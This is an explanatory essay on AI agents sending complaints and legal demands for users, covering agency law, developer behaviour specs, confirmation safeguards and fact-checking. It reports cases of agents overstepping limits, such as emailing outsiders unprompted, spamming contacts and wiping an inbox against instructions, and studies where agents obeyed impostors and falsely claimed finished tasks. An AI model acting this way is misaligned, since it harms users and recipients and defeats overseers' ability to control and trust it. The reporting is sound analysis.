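# How AI agents should make complaints, legal demands and escalations on a user's behalf

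## What a formal demand is and what changes when an AI agent sends it

A formal demand is a message in which the sender asserts a grievance or a right and asks the recipient to act. Examples include complaints to airlines, legal notices over unpaid invoices, requests that a website take down a copied photograph, and reports to a food safety inspector. Each contains at least one assertion, a statement of fact or law that can be true or false, such as "the flight left five hours late" or "the contract entitles me to a refund". Each also contains a request, usually with a consequence if the recipient ignores it. A customer who posts an angry review and asks for nothing has not made a formal demand, although a threat to post one can be part of a formal demand.

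Until recently, people wrote almost every formal demand themselves or paid someone else to write it. AI agents with access to email, web forms and phone lines can now handle the whole process, from the first complaint to a report to the authorities. How they should do it depends partly on their loyalty to the user, who may have a good claim but no time to pursue it, and partly on what they owe the recipient, who never chose to deal with an AI system and may have done nothing wrong.

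### The usual steps of a demand

Disputes tend to move from cheap, private steps to expensive, public ones. The names and deadlines of these steps differ between countries and industries.

The complaint comes first. The sender tells the firm or person responsible what happened, attaches any evidence and asks for a remedy, such as a refund or a repair. A customer service employee can often settle a small complaint immediately.

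If the firm refuses or does not answer, the sender can write a final letter before legal action. Americans usually call it a demand letter, and English lawyers call it a letter before claim. It sets out the facts, the sum claimed and a deadline, and warns that the sender will go to court if the recipient does not pay by then. In England and Wales, under the Practice Direction on Pre-Action Conduct, the recipient has 14 days to reply in a straightforward case and up to three months in a very complex one. When deciding who pays the costs, a judge can penalise a claimant who skipped the letter.

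A consumer can complain to a regulator or an ombudsman without going to court. Regulators supervise an industry and can fine a firm, but many do not settle individual disputes. An ombudsman does, usually at no charge to the consumer, and normally only after the firm has had a chance to resolve the complaint. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, for example, generally waits until the firm has given its final answer or eight weeks have passed.

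Going to court costs money and requires someone to vouch for the facts. In England, a claimant signs a statement of truth, and anyone who signs one without honestly believing it risks proceedings for contempt of court. Sending a complaint doesn't require a comparable signed statement.

The police deal with crimes such as theft and fraud, and do not collect debts. A person who reports a crime loses control of the matter, because police and prosecutors decide what happens next. Anyone can publicize a dispute at any point through a review, a social media post or a message to a journalist. Deleting the post later may not undo its effect, because copies can remain.

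Escalation means moving a demand to a harsher or higher step. Each move tends to bring in people who know less about the dispute than the two sides do, and it makes an error harder to undo. A firm that receives a mistaken complaint loses some time, but a delivery driver wrongly named as a thief in a police report may lose a job. The order of the steps is more a custom than a rule, since a burglary victim goes straight to the police and many customers start with a review.

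### The agent and the parties

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act. OpenAI (2025) explains how this works in its Model Spec, a public document on how the company wants its models to behave. The model writes a message addressed to a tool, such as a search engine or a mail program. The tool runs, and its result is added to the conversation. The model then runs again with that result in view, and this repeats until it ends its turn. OpenAI gives sending an email as an example of a tool action that is difficult or impossible to reverse.

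When a model drafts a complaint for the user to copy, the user can correct it or throw it away, but the same model with access to the user's mail account can send the complaint to a stranger. Some agents also run continuously. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes "dots", always-on agents that each have their own computer and work toward the user's goals across the apps the user connects.

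A demand sent by an AI agent involves four parties. Suppose a passenger asks a travel app to claim compensation for a late flight. The passenger is the user (in legal terms, the principal), for whom the agent acts. The airline is the recipient, which gets the demand and has given the agent no instructions. The company that runs the app is the deployer, and the company that trained the underlying model is the developer. One company can be both deployer and developer. In their own documents, Anthropic calls the deployer an "operator" and OpenAI calls it a "developer".

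The user is sometimes the stronger side. A landlord with two hundred flats can have an agent send letters about late rent to tenants who may not know which of the threats are real. A demand can also affect people other than its recipient, such as an employee accused by name in a complaint.

### What changes with an agent

The most obvious change is in how much time each side spends. Suppose a complaint takes a customer an hour to write and takes the firm twenty minutes to read, check against its records and answer. The customer spends three times as long as the firm, and so writes only when the matter seems worth an hour. With an agent, the customer might spend only a minute giving instructions. The firm still needs twenty minutes, possibly more if the letter is longer and cites more law. At twenty minutes, the firm would spend twenty times as long as the customer.

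The hour it used to take to write a complaint deterred trivial complaints, but it also deterred sound ones from people who had no time, wrote poorly in the local language or felt unsure of their rights. AI helps these people by making complaints quicker to write, which is also why AI-written complaints have surged. Recipients can use AI to read their mail faster, but that helps less when the facts are in dispute, because somebody may still have to ring the driver or look in the warehouse.

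A second difference is that the sender may never have read the letter. An employee who opens a complaint in a customer's name can usually assume that the customer looked it over and was willing to stand behind it, so a sentence like "I waited at home all day on Tuesday" counts as a kind of testimony. If an agent wrote that sentence from an empty calendar entry and the customer never read it, nobody has vouched for the claim, and the employee cannot tell that from the letter.

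An agent may also work while the user is asleep or in a meeting, and it can take the next step as soon as the firm replies or a deadline passes. A person who pursues a dispute by hand has to make a fresh effort for each letter, and the delay gives them time to calm down, find the missing receipt or decide that the money is not worth the trouble. An agent with a broad instruction such as "get my money back" could take a dispute that once lasted two months to its last step in a few days, without any further decision by the user.

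### What developers have published about people other than the user

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have each published a document on how they intend their models to behave. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" its document, and Anthropic makes a similar concession about its Claude models. The documents are therefore evidence of what the developers are aiming for, but only weak evidence of how a given agent will treat a recipient.

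Anthropic's, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), is the most explicit about the other side. It distinguishes principals (Anthropic, the deployer and the user), whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from everyone else. A recipient is not a principal, so Claude should treat an instruction in a recipient's email as information to take into account and need not obey it. The recipient's interests still count, and in a negotiation Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other party "without representing their interests". An agent that claims a refund may therefore argue only the user's case, but it may not lie to the seller, because Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with".

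How one-sided a letter may be is less clear. An advocate's letter is selective by nature, and Askell and colleagues count selective emphasis and misleading implication as ways to deceive, though that passage refers to false impressions in the user's mind. They also exempt "performative" assertions, which both speakers know are not the model's own views, such as a persuasive essay that a user requests. A user who asks for a forceful draft knows it is not the model's own view, but the seller who receives the letter may take every sentence at face value. The exemption therefore fits drafting much better than sending.

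The constitution also has a general standard on harm to third parties. Askell and colleagues compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but will not violate the safety codes that protect others. They hold uninstructed acts to a higher standard than instructed ones, and generally judge direct harm as worse than harm that occurs through another person's free choice. Both distinctions apply to formal demands. A model that drafts an unfair accusation has helped a user who may or may not send it, whereas an agent that sends the accusation does the harm directly. If the user never asked for the accusation, the higher standard applies as well. The constitution lists help with defamatory claims about real people among the things Anthropic would not want.

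Some of the firmest protections, however, cover only users. By default, Claude should not manipulate users against their interests, for example through false urgency or threats, even if a deployer tells it to. Recipients have no equivalent list of protections and must rely on the general rules on honesty and harm.

Anthropic does not want these rules to make Claude timid. Askell and colleagues write that unhelpfulness is never "trivially 'safe'", and they object to refusals that cite unlikely harms and to needless check-ins on simple tasks. They also suggest imagining that 1,000 users have sent the same message, because a model's response is more like a policy than a single choice. This exercise is useful for demands, because among 1,000 people who report a missing parcel, most are probably right, some are mistaken and a few are lying. A model would fail the first group by refusing to help,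 and would wrong many sellers by accusing them all of theft.

In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI requires a "scope of autonomy" that the user and the model both understand. The scope sets which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when the model must pause for approval. The model must stay within the scope even when going beyond it seems to be in the user's best interest. Every scope also includes a timer, after which the model must stop until the user confirms a new scope. According to OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, the aim is for the model to fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the world.

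Under the 2025 text, a model acting within the scope should keep side effects small and each action proportionate to the objective. OpenAI's list of side effects covers sending emails and spending money, including the small cost of generating text, but it omits the time a stranger spends reading that text. The closest provision is an instruction to prefer methods that the model can easily undo and that disturb the user and "non-users" as little as possible.

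Two further rules in the 2025 version limit what the model may start on its own. If a user is having trouble with a peer, the model can suggest ways to approach that person, but it must never message the peer on its own initiative. It also may not act as an enforcer of law or morality, and OpenAI gives whistleblowing as an example. Under these rules, an agent could help a user report a firm to a regulator, but it could not report the firm on its own initiative because it found something suspicious in the user's inbox.

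Anthropic therefore entitles the recipient to honesty and consideration regardless of what the user wants. OpenAI's rules on scope protect the recipient mostly incidentally, because an agent that does only what the user agreed to will send fewer surprising letters. If the user has knowingly agreed to a harsh campaign, those rules don't help, and the recipient's protection must come from the rule on side effects.

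OpenAI changed the authority level of that rule when it replaced the 2025 text on October 29, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found that the section on controlling side effects had moved from "root" level, which no user can override, to "user" level, which a user can override explicitly. Mowshowitz regrets the move, but passes on an assessment by Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's models, that it makes no functional difference given what users could already do. Users could already agree to side effects when they set the scope, and the new arrangement seems reasonable for side effects on the user's own money and files. A recipient is in a different position, because the user can now waive a rule that protects the recipient.

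But OpenAI has also organised the new version around five values, and one of them, care, covers people other than the user. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises care as including attention to the circumstances of those affected and respect for social and professional norms. Mowshowitz also quotes a passage in which OpenAI observes that a user might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this possibility and help the user think, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made. An agent with a complaint to send should therefore neither quietly soften the letter nor assume that an angry user wants to sue.

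KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, describes several new rules on context in OpenAI's Model Spec that matter for any agent that can read a mailbox. The model should keep what the user said separate from what it has inferred, and should not use information merely because it is available. Information that suits a private answer to the user may be inappropriate in an email to someone else. In OpenAI's example, a message to a user's colleagues must not reveal her pregnancy. When an action is costly or the situation is unclear, the model should state its assumption or ask. For example, an agent that pays invoices automatically should check with the user before paying one with changed bank details.

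Microsoft AI's newer *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* appeared as a 37-page draft in September 2026. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the company intends it to guide model development from 2027. Its main subject is human control over very capable AI. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. An agent that cannot get a refund by permitted means should therefore return to the user without one. But this rule concerns the agent's obedience, and the recipient of a demand can learn little from it about what treatment to expect.

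These provisions cover negotiations, emails, side effects and obedience in general terms, and none sets a rule for a complaint or a letter before legal action. The ban on whistleblowing comes closest to covering reports to an authority, but it deals with a model that acts unasked. The provisions leave open, for example, how sure an agent must be before it alleges a breach of contract, and whether it may threaten a lawsuit that the user has not decided to bring. OpenAI seems to expect such gaps. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that OpenAI revised the spec partly because models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not explicitly address.

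### The dishwasher case

Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the revised Spec is that many of its examples have obvious answers and so are little help with hard cases. The invented case below has a less obvious answer.

A user has an AI agent that can read her email. She tells it to get back the $640 she paid for a dishwasher, which she says never came. According to the seller's delivery record, the dishwasher went to a neighbour.

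## Getting the user's permission to send

A user who tells an agent to "get my money back" has not said how to do it. She probably expects the agent to write to the seller. She may or may not expect it to dispute the charge with her bank, and she could be appalled to learn that it has reported the seller to the police. Lawyers have long dealt with instructions like this, because people who hire human agents rarely spell everything out either.

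### How far an instruction reaches

Under agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, express authority covers what the principal told the agent to do, and implied authority covers what the agent can reasonably understand to be necessary for the task. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a document that must go by overnight mail. If the principal did not name a courier, the agent may choose one. If the spending limit is $100 and the deadline is 10 a.m., the agent could reasonably pick a $95 service over a $75 one that has been unreliable lately. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded that authority and may have to pay the extra $50.

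A user who asks an agent to get a refund implicitly permits it to find the order number, write to customer service, attach the receipt and answer a question about the delivery address. It is less clear whether she also permits it to dispute the charge through her bank, which is an ordinary way to recover money but may lead the seller to close her account. A reasonable agent would not take her request as permission to threaten a lawsuit or file a police report, because a threat forces her to follow through or back down, and a police report starts a process that she cannot stop.

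Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a recipient can hold a principal to what an agent did if the principal's own conduct made it reasonable to believe that the agent had permission. A user who connects an agent to her mailbox lets it write from her address, and the seller cannot see what she told it. If the agent accepts $400 to settle her $640 claim, she may be bound by that settlement even if she didn't approve it. A court might also bind her without relying on apparent authority, by treating the email as her own. *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li's article for actuaries, describes AI agents as tools whose actions the law attributes to their owners.

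Riedl and Desai argue that computer scientists have worked on incomplete instructions but have paid too little attention to third parties. Their usual model contains only an agent and the person who programs or uses it. Agency law adds the outsider who deals with the agent, and who needs to know that the agent acts for someone else in order to decide whether to do business with that person. Riedl and Desai also think computer scientists have neglected loyalty. In their example, an agent buys an item for $450 although another seller offers it for $425, because the company behind the agent has a deal with the first seller. An agent in a shopping app could similarly accept too small a refund from a seller that pays the app a commission.

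Riedl and Desai write about online commerce, where the third party usually wants the sale. The recipient of a formal demand did not ask for it, so neglecting third parties matters more when an agent sends one. Riedl and Desai also point out that human agents can face financial and even criminal penalties for misbehaviour, while software cannot. An AI agent's limits therefore have to come from its training and the product around it.

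### Letters that nobody approved

Several users have reported that agents contacted outsiders without permission, and the strength of the evidence varies a lot. In June 2026, a Claude agent reportedly emailed an embassy unprompted. If so, it had no instruction that it could have read as permission.

The best-known allegation that an agent sent a message without permission is poorly supported. In September 2026, Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) reported a user's claim that ChatGPT had written to the FBI from a linked Gmail account. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Emailed FBI From Connected Gmail, Vows 'No More' Unauthorised Actions* (2026) traces the story's spread to Katie Miller, an X user who shared screenshots of a Reddit discussion in a post that drew more than 8.2 million views. IBTimes UK found no independent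 evidence that the email was sent. The screenshots appear to show ChatGPT's own account of what it did, which is weak evidence because agents sometimes report actions they did not complete. A copy in the user's sent folder would be much stronger evidence. If the story is true, ChatGPT broke OpenAI's rule at the time against acting as an enforcer of the law.

The insurance story comes from a first-hand post by a user called Hormold. The post said that an agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to a person's accounts, had "accidentally started a fight with Lemonade Insurance" after misreading Hormold's response. Hormold wrote that after the agent's email, the insurer began to reinvestigate the case "instead of instantly rejecting it". The post ended with thanks to the AI and now appears among the praise on OpenClaw's *Shoutouts* page. Ferraro (2025)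 retold the story as a warning in *Is OpenClaw Safe?*, a blog post for a company that sells virtual payment cards, and Li then cited Ferraro for it. All three publications rely on Hormold's word, and none includes the email or the insurer's side.

Hormold may well have gained from the error. If the insurer had been about to reject a good claim, the email corrected an injustice, but if the claim was bad, the insurer spent time on a letter nobody meant to send. Agency law lets a principal ratify an act, meaning approve it afterwards, and a user who knowingly keeps the benefit may have done so. But the agent could not have predicted that its misreading would turn out well, and the same mistake in another case might have led it to tell an insurer that the customer was withdrawing the claim.

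A better-attested case involves ordinary messages rather than demands. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that Chris Boyd, a software engineer, gave OpenClaw access to iMessage. Boyd says it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed random contacts. The case shows how quickly an agent can reach strangers once it has a way to send messages.

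### Confirmation in products

The usual safeguard is confirmation, in which the agent gets the user's approval before it acts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an early version. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent, a model that could operate a web browser, to ask before it completed a purchase, sent an email or otherwise changed something in the outside world. The user could review the current state, then approve the action, correct the agent or redirect it.

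In OpenAI's tests, the agent asked for confirmation 91.0% of the time when it should have, although OpenAI says that flaws in the test made this figure too low. Two versions of its predecessor, Operator, scored 90.8% and 92.1%. For "high-stakes communications" the agent's rate was 99.9%. How well this protects a recipient depends on which messages count as high-stakes. A police report surely does, but a first complaint that accuses a shop of keeping a customer's money might not. The tests also measured only missed confirmations, so a useless agent that asked before every click would have scored 100%.

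OpenAI added a second safeguard called Watch Mode. When the agent was working in a sensitive place, such as a logged-in email account, it stopped if the user became inactive or left the conversation. This suits an agent that works for ten minutes while the user watches, but not an always-on agent, which is meant to work while the user is away.

Practice in 2026 is uneven. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, warns that OpenClaw has limited built-in security controls and that users should be ready to add their own guardrails. OECD's *ChatGPT Integration on Mac Sends iMessages Without User Consent* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a flaw that let ChatGPT send messages without approval. OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026) describes an assistant that reportedly emailed people without consent during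 private testing and kept reading inboxes after users revoked its access. Both entries are AI-generated summaries of news coverage, so they are better evidence of complaints than of exactly what went wrong.

For demands, a mail tool that holds every outgoing message until the user presses a button is safer than relying on the model to wait for permission. Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent started wiping the inbox anyway, as 3DTested's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director* recounts. The mail tool would hold a message even if the model ignored an instruction to wait. Training the model to ask is useful mainly for deciding which messages need confirmation.

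### Approving each letter or approving a plan

An approval button can cause approval fatigue. After twenty-nine requests that were fine, a user may approve the thirtieth without reading it. Coding agents already give users a choice between constant requests and none. When the programmer Simon Willison tried a remote-control feature of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, he had to approve every new action. Claude Code also has a setting, with "dangerously" in its name, that turns the requests off.

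Alternatively, the user can approve a plan with limits. For a refund, the plan could name the firm the agent may write to, the facts it may assert, the sum it may claim, the number of reminders it may send and the date it must stop. OpenAI's "scope of autonomy", which includes a timer, is a general version of this idea. The user can consider the plan carefully once instead of hastily approving each message, and the agent can answer the firm while she is at work.

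A user who approves only a plan cannot vouch for letters that have not been written yet. She might approve the plan on Monday, and the agent might write a letter on Thursday, after the seller has sent a new explanation. Approving each letter lets her check its assertions, and she may be the only person who knows whether they are true. For most disputes, a combination of plan approval and letter approval seems best. The user reads the first letter in full and approves a plan for routine follow-up. The agent asks her again before it adds an assertion, writes to someone new, makes a threat or gives something up.

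### When asking is worth the trouble

The agent should ask the user before sending a letter if the chance of a mistake, multiplied by the cost of that mistake, exceeds the cost of asking. For example, if a mistaken letter would cost $200 and an interruption takes $5 worth of the user's time, the agent should ask when the chance of a mistake is more than 2.5% ($5 ÷ $200).

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive this rule formally. They use "escalate" for what is called confirmation here. If *p* is the agent's chance of being right, the expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) times the cost of an error, so asking is cheaper whenever *p* is below

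1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error).

In their model, the human who delegated the task pays both costs, but the recipient's losses should count too. If the mistaken letter costs the seller another $300, the total is $500 and the threshold rises to 99%. A false police report could get someone fired, which puts the threshold for police reports so close to 100% that the agent should always ask.

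The model also depends on the user answering correctly. If a tired user catches only half of the errors she is asked about, asking prevents only half of the expected loss, and the threshold in the $200 example falls from 97.5% to 95%. An agent that asks about trivia adds to this approval fatigue, making the user more likely to miss an error in a serious letter later.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether language models behave anything like this. They had eight models predict recorded human decisions: whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would find a Wikipedia comment toxic and which of two films a viewer would prefer. A fifth set, of moral dilemmas involving self-driving cars, served as an extra check. The model usually received a hint about how reliable a prediction would be, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants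 with a credit score above 700. After making each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or hand the decision to a human.

Every model asked less often as the stated accuracy rose, but the accuracy above which they acted more often than they asked varied widely. This threshold was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano, both from OpenAI. For Alibaba's two Qwen models, it was 56% and 81%. Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B were so cautious that their fitted thresholds were above 100%. The researchers had not yet told the models how serious an error would be, so none of these thresholds was wrong in itself. But a deployer who swaps one model for another could change how often an agent sends letters without asking, even if its instructions stay the same, and neither model size nor family predicted the direction of the change.

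The models also misjudged their own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint and inferred each model's estimate of its accuracy from how often it asked. The estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. GPT-5-mini's implied estimate was close to its true accuracy overall (80% against 78%), but it was up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments. In the $200 example, an agent that overrates its accuracy by ten points would send letters when it is only 87.5% likely to be right, accepting an expected loss of $25 to avoid the $5 cost of asking.

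The researchers then told the models that a wrong action was four times as bad as asking, which makes 75% the right confidence threshold for acting. This barely helped Qwen3.5-9B, whose share of correct choices between acting and asking rose from 62.0% to 63.9%. Longer reasoning alone did not help either (61.9%), but the two together raised the share to 78.8%. GPT-5-mini improved from 64.7% to 75.8% when told this ratio, and to 87.1% when it also reasoned for longer. A deployer can therefore reduce these errors, though not eliminate them, by stating in the agent's instructions how bad a wrong action is compared with asking, and by letting it reason at length.

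Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked best. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that read the accuracy from the hint, calculated the expected loss from not asking and compared it with the loss from asking. The model then chose correctly in essentially every case, including the film choices, which were not in its training data. Without the hint, its score fell to about 84% because it made up accuracy figures and calculated with those. It had learned the arithmetic but not how to judge its own reliability. That judgment is the harder part of the problem, and an agent sending a formal demand still has to make it, because no one gives it a reliable accuracy figure for a claim such as that a parcel never arrived.

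### Whose approval counts

An agent that asks for permission at the right moment can still accept an answer from the wrong person. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenClaw agents their own email accounts, memory and largely unrestricted control of a virtual computer. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave by talking to them over email and Discord. Each agent had an owner who controlled it, and everyone else was a non-owner with no authority over it.

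The agents in Shapira and colleagues' study sometimes obeyed people who were not their owners, and an impostor could pass as an owner. Shapira and colleagues warn against treating a displayed identity as verified authority. In several cases, agents said they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. Some of the attacks failed, and because the study was designed to find weaknesses, it does not show how often an ordinary agent would make these mistakes. The agents tended to ask their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to work independently, but this did not protect them from taking orders from strangers.

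The recipient of a demand does not own the agent, but has a reason to influence it and is expected to write to it. A seller could reply, "Your customer phoned us and agreed to close the case." The agent should check that claim with the user. It also should not accept an email as approval just because it carries the user's name. Both the request for approval and the user's answer should go through a channel that the recipient cannot write to, such as an app the user is logged in to.

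### Approval in the dishwasher case

The user's instruction to get back the $640 permits some of the work. But the first letter is riskier than it looks because, according to the delivery record, the dishwasher was left with a neighbour. If the agent is therefore only 70% sure the claim is right, and a mistaken letter would cost $200, the expected loss from sending it is $60, far more than the $5 cost of asking the user. The steps below assume that she approves the first letter and a plan for two reminders together.

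| Step | Fresh approval? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search her mailbox for the order and receipt | No | The task requires it, and nothing leaves the mailbox |
| Send the first complaint | Yes | It asserts in her name that the dishwasher never came |
| Give the seller the order number | No | It adds no new claim |
| Send the two reminders | No | The plan covers them |
| Write to the neighbour | Yes | The neighbour is a new recipient, and she has to live next door |
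| Accept a replacement or part of the money | Yes | She would give up some of what she asked for |
| Dispute the charge with her bank | Yes | It brings in a third party and may cost her the account with the seller |
| Threaten court or a bad review | Yes | Only she can decide whether she would do it |
| Report a theft to the police | Yes, at the time | She cannot call it off, and the facts may have changed since she approved the plan |

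If the user does not answer, the agent should wait, because silence is not approval. If there is a deadline, such as the last day to dispute a charge, the agent should ask early enough for the user to reply before then.

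## Checking the facts before asserting them

A user's approval shows that she wants to send a letter, but the letter may still contain false claims. She can vouch for what she saw but may be unable to judge a claim about consumer law. The agent should therefore check the claims in a draft before asking her to approve it.

### One assertion at a time

The complaint "You lost my suitcase and ignored both my emails" makes at least four assertions: the airline took charge of the suitcase, the airline lost it, the passenger sent two emails, and nobody answered them. Some of these can be true while others are false, so the agent has to split the draft into assertions and check each one separately.

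It helps to label each assertion by what it rests on, because a memory, a receipt and a rule of law need different checks.

| Basis | Assertion | Check | Wording if nothing contradicts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's word | The suitcase held a camera | Ask her what she packed, and look for a receipt or photo | "She reports that the suitcase held a camera" |
| A document | She handed over one suitcase | Open the baggage receipt and compare the name, flight and date | "She checked in one suitcase (receipt attached)" |
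| An inference | The airline ignored her emails | Look in the spam folder, and confirm that she used the right address | "She has found no reply to her two emails" |
| A statement of law | The airline owes her the full value | Read the current rule, including its limits and deadlines | "She claims her loss up to the limit in the Montreal Convention" |

The agent should also look for evidence that the recipient is right. Searching the mailbox for "lost suitcase" will mostly turn up the passenger's own complaints, so the agent should search for everything the airline sent, which might include an offer to deliver the suitcase or a payment that she accepted in full settlement.

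The wording should match the evidence. In a complaint to an airline, "You failed to return her suitcase" combines a fact (the user does not have it) with a judgement (the airline had a duty and broke it), so the agent should write it only after checking both. If the agent has only the user's account, it can write "she reports that the suitcase has not arrived". It should state well-documented facts without hedging, because a letter that hedges everything is easy to refuse.

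An agent needs to check a claim even if it softens the wording. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a brief in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees. After the other side objected to invented quotations, the lawyer admitted revising the brief with an AI tool without verifying the citations, and filed a correction. The corrected brief dropped the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. An agent makes the same mistake if it changes "you failed to" to "it appears that you failed to" without opening another document.

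### How small error rates add up

Suppose a letter contains eight assertions, each 97% likely to be right, and an error in one makes an error in another no more likely. The chance that all eight are right is

0.97⁸ ≈ 0.78,

which leaves about a 22% chance of at least one error. A single user might accept that risk. A deployer whose agents send 10,000 such letters would send some 2,200 faulty ones.

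If each assertion is 97% reliable, a letter with eight assertions has a 22% chance of containing an error. Reducing that to 1% would require each assertion to be about 99.9% reliable. It is easier to make fewer assertions: a letter with four has an 11% chance of an error, and many complaints need no more than four. A second check that catches 80% of errors would also reduce the chance of an error in an eight-assertion letter to just under 5%.

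Errors often share a cause. If the agent opens the wrong order, the date, the price and the product will probably all be wrong. At a 3% error rate, ten thousand letters with eight assertions each would contain about 2,400 wrong assertions, whether the errors were spread out or clustered. But if each letter were either entirely right or entirely wrong, those errors would fall in only 300 letters. The agent should therefore first check the facts that the others depend on, such as the order number.

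In tests of legal work, AI similarly gets most parts of a task right but often misses some. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), updated in November, gives agents legal tasks and counts a task as passed only if the result meets every criterion. The top model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3% of the criteria but passed only 27.1% of the tasks. In Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), an August test of research questions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 earned 90.6% of the available points but included every required element in only 55.3% of its answers.

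The research questions had about nine required elements on average. If misses were independent, a model that earned 90.6% of the points would have answered only about 40% of the questions completely. The actual figure was higher, which suggests that misses cluster in the hard questions, although the varying number of elements also contributes. Many of the misses may be omissions rather than false statements, so neither test measures how often a complaint would contain an error. Still, the results show that a high score on the parts is weak evidence that a whole letter is sound.

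### Legal standards for claims sent in bulk

Copyright owners were sending automated demands long before AI agents existed. Under section 512 of the US Copyright Act, an owner can ask a website or search engine to remove infringing material, and a service that complies promptly is protected from liability. The notice must state that the complaining party has a "good faith belief" that neither the owner nor the law permits the use, and that the notice is accurate. Only the claim to act for the owner is made under penalty of perjury. Under section 512(f), anyone who knowingly and materially misrepresents that something infringes must pay the resulting damages, including legal fees.

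*Lenz v. Universal* tested what the good-faith statement requires. In 2007 Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second video of her toddler dancing to a Prince song, and Universal Music asked YouTube to take it down. A Universal employee had watched the video, but the company's review guidelines did not mention fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. A federal appeals court held that the law authorises fair use, so a sender must consider it before stating a good-faith belief that the use is unlawful.

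However, the court required only an honest belief, even if it was wrong or unreasonable. A sender who merely claims to have considered fair use can be liable, and deliberately avoiding the truth can count as knowledge. But a sender who makes an honest mistake is not liable under section 512(f), so the person accused of infringement has little protection against carelessness.

This standard is hard to apply to AI agents because it depends on what somebody believed, and a user who has never read the notice has formed no belief about the particular video. The *Lenz* court suggested in its first opinion, in 2015, that computer algorithms might be a good-faith way to handle large volumes of material. It removed that passage in 2016, so the case does not settle how much of the review may be left to software.

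Google's search service received fewer than 100 takedown requests in 2009 and 345 million in 2014, according to Copyright Evidence's *Karaganis and Urban (2015)*. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a sample of about 1,800 of the 108 million requests that Google Search received over six months in 2013. It found that 4.2% were fundamentally flawed because the targeted material clearly did not match the work the sender claimed to be protecting. At that rate, about 4.5 million of the 108 million requests would be flawed.

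Nearly all of the sampled requests targeted file-sharing sites, where infringement should be easy to identify. Google granted 97.5% of requests on average. If that rate held during those six months, Google would have granted about 1.8 million flawed requests even if every request it refused was flawed. The sender's own checks therefore mattered a great deal. Urban and colleagues found mistakes by both bots and humans, and *Lenz* shows how a human reviewer can miss a problem they weren't asked to look for.

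AI agents could extend this kind of automation to claims that used to need a person. In the essay *Automating Extortion*, law student Davis imagines one agent that searches for images vaguely resembling protected work, another that drafts demand letters and a third that negotiates with the recipients. A deployer who deliberately set such a loose test would struggle to claim they honestly believed each accusation, but a small business might pay before anyone challenged that claim.

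US debt-collection law comes closer to requiring a check of every letter. Philip Jackson, a lawyer, let a collection agency put his letterhead and a copy of his signature on computer-generated letters. He approved the standard text but did not review the debtors' files. In *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), a federal appeals court held that the letters were deceptive because a lawyer's signature implies that the lawyer has considered the individual case. The same court later accepted a law firm's letter that clearly stated no lawyer had yet reviewed the account.

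The *Clomon* rule covers debt collectors, so it does not bind a shopper who wants a refund, but its reasoning is still useful. A user who approves a plan for an agent's future letters is in much the same position as Jackson, who approved a template. If a letter implies that the user has checked its facts, the user should have checked them.

Court filings have a stricter standard. Under Rule 11 of the US federal rules, a person who files a document must first make a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. This applies equally to people without lawyers, as Mohamed and Curran (2026) point out in *When AI-Generated Letters, Complaints, and Claims Become Litigation Pressure*, a law firm's advice to businesses. They also list newer orders on AI, including those of the state trial courts in Miami-Dade and Broward counties in Florida, which since May 2026 have required filers who use generative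 AI to disclose it and certify that they checked the content.

Rule 11 also allows a litigant to make an allegation that still lacks evidence if they identify it as such and are likely to find the evidence. This is similar to labelling which facts the user reports and which a document proves. Rule 11 does not apply to letters sent before a lawsuit, but a claim that the user could not responsibly file in court is a poor basis for a letter that warns of legal action.

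### Invented and misused citations

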